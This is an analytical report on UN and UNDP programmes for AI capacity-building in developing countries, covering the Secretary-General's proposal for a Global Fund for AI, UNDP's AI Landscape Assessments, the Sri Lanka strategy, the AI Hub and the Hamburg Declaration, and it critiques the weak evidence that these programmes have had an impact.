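In July 2025, the Secretary-General answered the request in paragraph 63 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that build the most advanced models. Its main proposal is a Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, to help countries in the lowest tier reach the next one within two to four years. This is broadly consistent with the Advisory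 Body's yearly estimate, which would add up to between $700 million and $4 billion over the same period.

Each country would get a basic set of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national AI strategy and links to international work. In 2024, 59 percent of UN member states had no such strategy, and among the least developed countries the share was 84 percent. The Secretary-General warned that other new AI funds, many of them national or regional, could miss 48 vulnerable states outside Africa. Several funders had announced large sums without saying clearly where the money would come from.

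The same objection applies to the Secretary-General's own proposal. Governments and philanthropists would provide most of the money voluntarily, and large technology platforms might add 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. To raise $1 billion this way, the platforms would have to apply the contribution to between $2 trillion and $10 trillion of transactions. He modeled this contribution on a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but he proposed a donation instead of a tax, so companies could decline.

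His other ideas include bonds that donors would repay over many years, and debt relief for countries that invest the savings in AI. He also suggested a platform for funders to coordinate, and a way to match donated computing time or training with countries that need it. He invited governments to offer national centres for a UN-supported network, which retains part of the Advisory Body's capacity network.

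UNDP is more visible here than in the Advisory Body's report. The Secretary-General listed AILA and UNDP's AI Readiness Assessment first among examples of UN work that needed steadier funding and better coordination. He cited UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* on the barriers countries face in using AI. He also said that any new fund should complement the Joint SDG Fund, though he repeated the criticism that the older fund has little AI expertise and does not always pay governments directly.

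He did not say who should administer the new fund. UNDP's trust fund office would be an obvious candidate, since it already administers the Joint SDG Fund and the proposal borrows from how such pooled funds work. UNDP would then handle the money, but a steering committee of donors, UN entities and others would guide decisions on how to use it.

The finance study that governments requested from UNGIS in December 2025 may help them choose between the Secretary-General's options, but it does not give any country computing power or trained staff.

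### The UN office and its project fund

The Advisory Body had suggested that UNDP and other agencies could lend staff to an AI office. In paragraph 72 of the Compact, governments instead asked for an office covering digital cooperation as a whole, which became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The paragraph does not provide for agencies to lend it staff.

UNDP has a practical link to some of the follow-up through the Digital Cooperation Fund, listed on the website of the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office. One part of the fund is open to proposals that follow up the Advisory Body's work and the Compact's commitments on AI. Another supports common standards for digital public infrastructure that protect human rights, a subject on which UNDP has more experience. The fund's description does not give UNDP a role in choosing projects.

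## How UNDP builds AI capacity in developing countries

While governments discussed a global fund for AI, UNDP was expanding its own AI programmes. In 2025 its Digital, AI and Innovation Hub launched the AI Sprint, which helps governments adopt AI and prepares UNDP's own staff to use it. By mid-2026 the AI Sprint was supporting more than 60 projects in over 40 countries, according to UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* (2026).

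### Why UNDP does this work

UNDP warns that AI may widen inequality between countries. Its report *The Next Great Divergence* says that two in three people in some high-income economies already use AI tools, compared with about 5 percent in many low-income countries. It also counts 1.2 billion AI users worldwide, nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. Developing countries usually include China and India, so that share is weak evidence about AI use in the poorest ones.

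UNDP wants countries to have "agency" as well as more AI users. By agency it means the ability to choose how they adopt AI, adapt it to local needs and respond when it fails. A ministry can buy an AI system and still be unable to tell whether the system wrongly delays people's benefits. UNDP accepts that "most countries will not build frontier models", the most advanced kind, but wants them to know enough to choose well among systems that others have built.

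UNDP relies on its country offices to turn governments' many requests for capacity building, and broad commitments like the Compact's on AI capacity, into national projects. The offices also help decide where the work happens, so some of the demand for UNDP's AI work comes from within UNDP. For the AI Sprint, UNDP asked them where they wanted to do more on AI, then selected countries in Europe and Central Asia for help with strategies, assessments and other needs.

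### How an AI Landscape Assessment works

A country's work with UNDP on AI often begins with an AI Landscape Assessment (AILA). UNDP carries one out when the government wants one and the assessment fits UNDP's priorities there. The team interviews experts, consults people in government, business, universities and civil society, and adds data from global indexes.

UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment* describes three areas that the team examines. The first is the "AI ecosystem", meaning data, talent, infrastructure and sustainability. The second is how the government uses AI, and whether it has the leadership and digital systems to use it well. The third is regulation and ethics, including the laws that protect people from harm. The government gets non-binding recommendations that it can use in a strategy, policy or investment plan.

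By November 2024, UNDP had assessed seven countries: Sri Lanka, Colombia, Bhutan, Rwanda, Montenegro, Ecuador and Viet Nam. Four more assessments were under way or planned. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (July 2026) draws on 26 completed assessments and mentions 10 more under way. UNDP's website also gives totals of "more than 15" and 21, which are probably older.

UNDP found that AI often enters governments through software purchases and suppliers' platforms before anyone has set up a way to oversee it. It concludes that an assessment should look for existing risks and dependencies, as well as prepare a country for AI it might adopt later. This is useful advice for a government whose staff already use AI. UNDP does not rank the countries it studied and says they are not a representative sample.

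### Overlap with UNESCO's tool

UNESCO designed its Readiness Assessment Methodology to help governments apply its Recommendation on AI ethics. The method covers a country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technology. AILA puts more weight on development priorities and on the government's own use of AI. But both tools cover regulation, ethics, skills and infrastructure, so a country that uses both will answer many similar questions.

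UNDP says that AILA complements UNESCO's tool, and the two agencies have worked together on assessments. That could work well if UNESCO concentrated on ethics and law while UNDP helped ministries carry out the recommendations. However, ITU also has its own framework, and published a second version in *AI Ready* (2026). UNDP also describes an "AI Readiness Assessment" that it developed within the UN's inter-agency working group on AI. It used the same name for its early work in Sri Lanka, which it now counts as an AILA.

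In 2024 UNDP listed duplication among the obstacles to digital development and argued for building on existing systems. It is also contributing to a UN AI Resource Hub, which is meant to help countries find expertise and tools. The hub would help, but a small ministry would gain more from a single assessment that all three agencies accepted.

### Sri Lanka, from assessment to strategy

Sri Lanka shows what an assessment can contribute and the limits of its influence, since the government had decided to write a national AI strategy before UNDP began its assessment. The president appointed a committee to write the strategy in 2023. That October, staff from the Chief Digital Office travelled to Sri Lanka to interview officials and others, as UNDP's *Stepping into the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes. UNDP also held a workshop for more than 80 public officials to launch a survey.

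The committee published its draft, the Government of Sri Lanka's *AI Sri Lanka 2028* (2024), in July 2024. UNDP's assessment was still "forthcoming", but the draft cites its preliminary findings twice in reviewing the country's readiness. UNDP found that new university degrees in AI were a good step, but that too little spending on maintenance had caused outages and storage shortages on the government's cloud system, which slowed the move to digital services. The draft also draws on international indexes of AI readiness, innovation and data.

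UNDP later wrote that Sri Lanka had developed the strategy "based on insights from the AILA". This probably overstates the assessment's importance and leaves out the staff UNDP sent, who influenced the strategy more than the assessment's findings did. In the foreword, the committee's chair, Romesh Ranawana, thanks UNDP for funding and for staff "who played a key role in writing the strategy". A government source told Weerasinghe much the same in *New National Artificial Intelligence Strategy aligns with national and international best practices*.

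Sri Lanka's draft AI strategy included plans for a National Centre for AI to lead the work, along with better data, training and projects in areas such as health and farming. Ministers approved the strategy on 26 August 2024 (Sri Lanka Cabinet of Ministers, *Cabinet Decisions taken at the Cabinet Meeting conducted on 26-08-2024*, 2024). A new government took office the following month. It held a public consultation on the strategy with UNDP in January 2025 and planned to spend 750 million rupees on a "National AI Drive" that year.

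In June 2025 the state technology agency, ICTA, announced that it would dissolve the government's AI advisory committee and take over its work. ICTA's *National AI Policy Development & Implementation to be Institutionalised within GovTech* (2025) lists "formulation of the National AI & Data Strategy" among the tasks. The new government apparently planned to rewrite, or at least revise, a strategy that ministers had approved ten months earlier.

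Progress since then looks slow. The drafters had wanted to revive the government's open data portal, but in February 2026 a data scientist told the Sunday Times' *AI Crossroads* (2026) that it was still unused. In June the Cabinet approved the drafting of a law to create new digital institutions, which would also cover AI. In July a planned National AI Institute still did not exist, according to Daily FT's *SLT-Mobitel champions National AI Institute to power Sri Lanka's AI future*.

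UNDP can't be blamed for most of this. According to the auditor's findings in the *Performance Report 2024* (2026) of Sri Lanka's Ministry of Digital Economy, the ministry finished only 8 of the 24 projects it had planned to complete in 2024. It also spent just 18 percent of its capital budget. A ministry with these problems would struggle to carry out even an excellent strategy. UNDP might have done more good by helping it buy and manage technology than by helping write another plan.

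### The AI Hub for Sustainable Development

UNDP tries to help local developers get computing power and money, which assessments don't provide, through the AI Hub for Sustainable Development. This is separate from UNDP's own Digital, AI and Innovation Hub. UNDP designed the AI Hub with Italy during Italy's 2024 presidency of the G7, after consulting more than 500 people and organisations. The two launched it at that year's UN General Assembly. It is meant to help African countries get representative data, affordable "green" computing, trained people and good policies, partly by bringing in private companies.

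The AI Hub began with two pilots. One, which helps young companies grow, received applications from more than 350 start-ups in nine African countries. The other brought together over 80 language specialists and developers from more than 30 countries to digitise languages with little online text. According to UNDP, AI effectively supports fewer than 100 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The numbers of applicants and participants show that people wanted help, but not whether the pilots worked.

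By June 2026 the AI Hub had 18 partner countries. It had "mobilized" 1.5 million GPU hours (time on the processors that run AI), supported 54 innovators and started more than 65 collaborations, according to *One Year of the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI* (2026), by UNDP and Germany's development ministry, BMZ. The computing time is roughly equal to 170 processors running nonstop for a year. Shared equally among the 54 innovators, it would come to about 28,000 hours each, which is enough for a small team to adapt an existing model to a local language but far too little to train one of the most advanced models.

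It is also unclear how much of this time anyone has used, since "mobilized" could include time that providers have only promised. G7 ministers renewed their support for the AI Hub in May 2026, but a count of the products people now use would be better evidence of its value.

### The Hamburg Declaration

UNDP and BMZ launched the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI for the SDGs in June 2025, after a year of consultations. They describe it as the first global declaration on AI and development cooperation that is open to governments, companies and civil society. Its supporters commit to AI that is inclusive, fair, sustainable and in line with the priorities of the global South. Its principles fall under five headings taken from the UN's 2030 Agenda: people, planet, prosperity, peace and partnerships.

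Governments, regional bodies, companies, charities and research institutes have endorsed the Declaration. A year after its launch, UNDP and BMZ published selected results based on reports from endorsers. The table separates some of these results into activities and changes in policy or services.

| Organisation or programme | Reported result | What kind of result it is |
|---|---|---|
| FAIR Forward, a German aid programme | Over 256,000 people trained in Africa and Asia | Activity |
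| FAIR Forward | 91 open data sets and more than 50 open AI models and components | Tools, with no figures on use |
| East African Community | 320 policymakers trained in eight countries | Activity |
| East African Community | A regional AI strategy | Policy |
| GSMA, the mobile industry's association | £1.8 million for eight AI companies | Funding |
| UNICEF | 270,000 children reached through immunisation work that uses AI | Service, though AI's contribution is unclear |
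| KfW, Germany's development bank | A free tool for checking projects for risks to human rights | Tool, with no figures on use |

Some of this work is impressive, but the Declaration may have had little to do with it. The results also include the AI Hub, which UNDP launched nine months before the Declaration. UNDP and BMZ chose which examples to publish, and they do not separate what endorsers did because of the Declaration from what they would have done anyway. The Declaration may still help these organisations share tools and find partners.

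The endorsers reported shortages of computing power and skills, difficulty putting principles into practice, and too many organisations with overlapping or unclear roles.

### Training officials and managing risks

UNDP works with ITU to train officials and businesspeople in AI and cybersecurity, online and in person. It also trains members of parliament and their senior staff to regulate and oversee AI. UNDP says it has helped public leaders in more than 80 developing countries and island states learn to govern and use new technologies, including AI. On the AI Sprint's website, UNDP says 10 countries have been trained in "AI for government". The smaller figure is a better guide to its AI training because the larger one includes other technologies.

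UNDP considers most AI training for governments "shallow awareness-raising" and says its own courses teach officials to question AI systems and help design them. This is the right aim, since an official who has only heard a lecture on AI ethics will find it hard to challenge a supplier. UNDP could test its claim by checking a year later whether former students had rejected a poor product or written better terms into a contract.

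UNDP's trust and safety work deals with harms from AI that people already use, such as scams, biased decisions and false information. Its Trust and Safety Reimagined Lab brought together 17 teams from around the world to develop practical tools for governments. The teams' subjects include how people can tell real media from fake and how small states can use AI safely. In Rwanda, UNDP found that public bodies needed to agree on who handles AI risks and when to escalate problems, which a government can act on without spending much.

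### What the evidence shows

UNDP has good evidence that it has been active and some evidence that it has influenced policy. Besides its work in Sri Lanka, it helped Mauritius produce a national AI strategy and guidelines, and it helped Ecuador plan a regulatory sandbox for AI. Evidence that its AI work has improved public services is much weaker. For example, UNDP supported DiCRA, an open AI tool that identifies farms at risk from climate change across more than 50 million hectares in India, but that figure doesn't measure how many farmers avoided losses.

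UNDP's own reporting system encourages this kind of counting, with indicators such as the number of digital assessments completed and staff trained. UNDP rightly acknowledges that the results of digital investments, good or bad, can be hard to measure or to trace to a cause. A national strategy may also take years to have any effect. But UNDP has now completed 26 assessments, enough to check which recommendations governments followed. Ideally, its Independent Evaluation Office or outside researchers would do this, since nearly all the figures above come from UNDP and its partners.

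### Donors, companies and advanced AI

Much of this work depends on a few donors and technology companies. Germany co-leads the Hamburg Declaration and Italy co-leads the AI Hub. UNDP has worked with Google on training in Africa, with Intel on AI skills, and with the telecoms company e& in Arab states. These companies have expertise and equipment that UNDP lacks, and without them poor countries would probably wait longer for help. But a company that trains officials may later want to sell to their ministry. UNDP warns that governments often adopt AI through suppliers before they can judge it, so UNDP should be especially careful about who teaches its courses. Open models and data sets reduce the risk because a government can use them without committing to one supplier.

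Falling development budgets raise the question of whether poor countries should spend money on AI at all. Opp told GZERO Media that AI could speed up work on health, public services and the economy, but could not replace strong institutions and investment. He said UNDP "would be pushing on the technology front anyway", even without the cuts. His answer is sensible, but it doesn't help a health minister decide whether to pay for an AI system or for more nurses, and neither do UNDP's counts of assessments and training.

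UNDP also gives little attention to the risks of the most advanced models, such as large-scale cyberattacks or systems that people cannot control. This is understandable, because few of the governments it advises have any say over how companies build these models, while scams and faulty benefit systems already harm their citizens. But even a country that builds no advanced models could have its banks and power grid attacked with one from abroad, and it would need people who knew how to respond. UNDP could address this in its existing work, for example by including serious incidents from foreign models in its advice on who handles AI risks.
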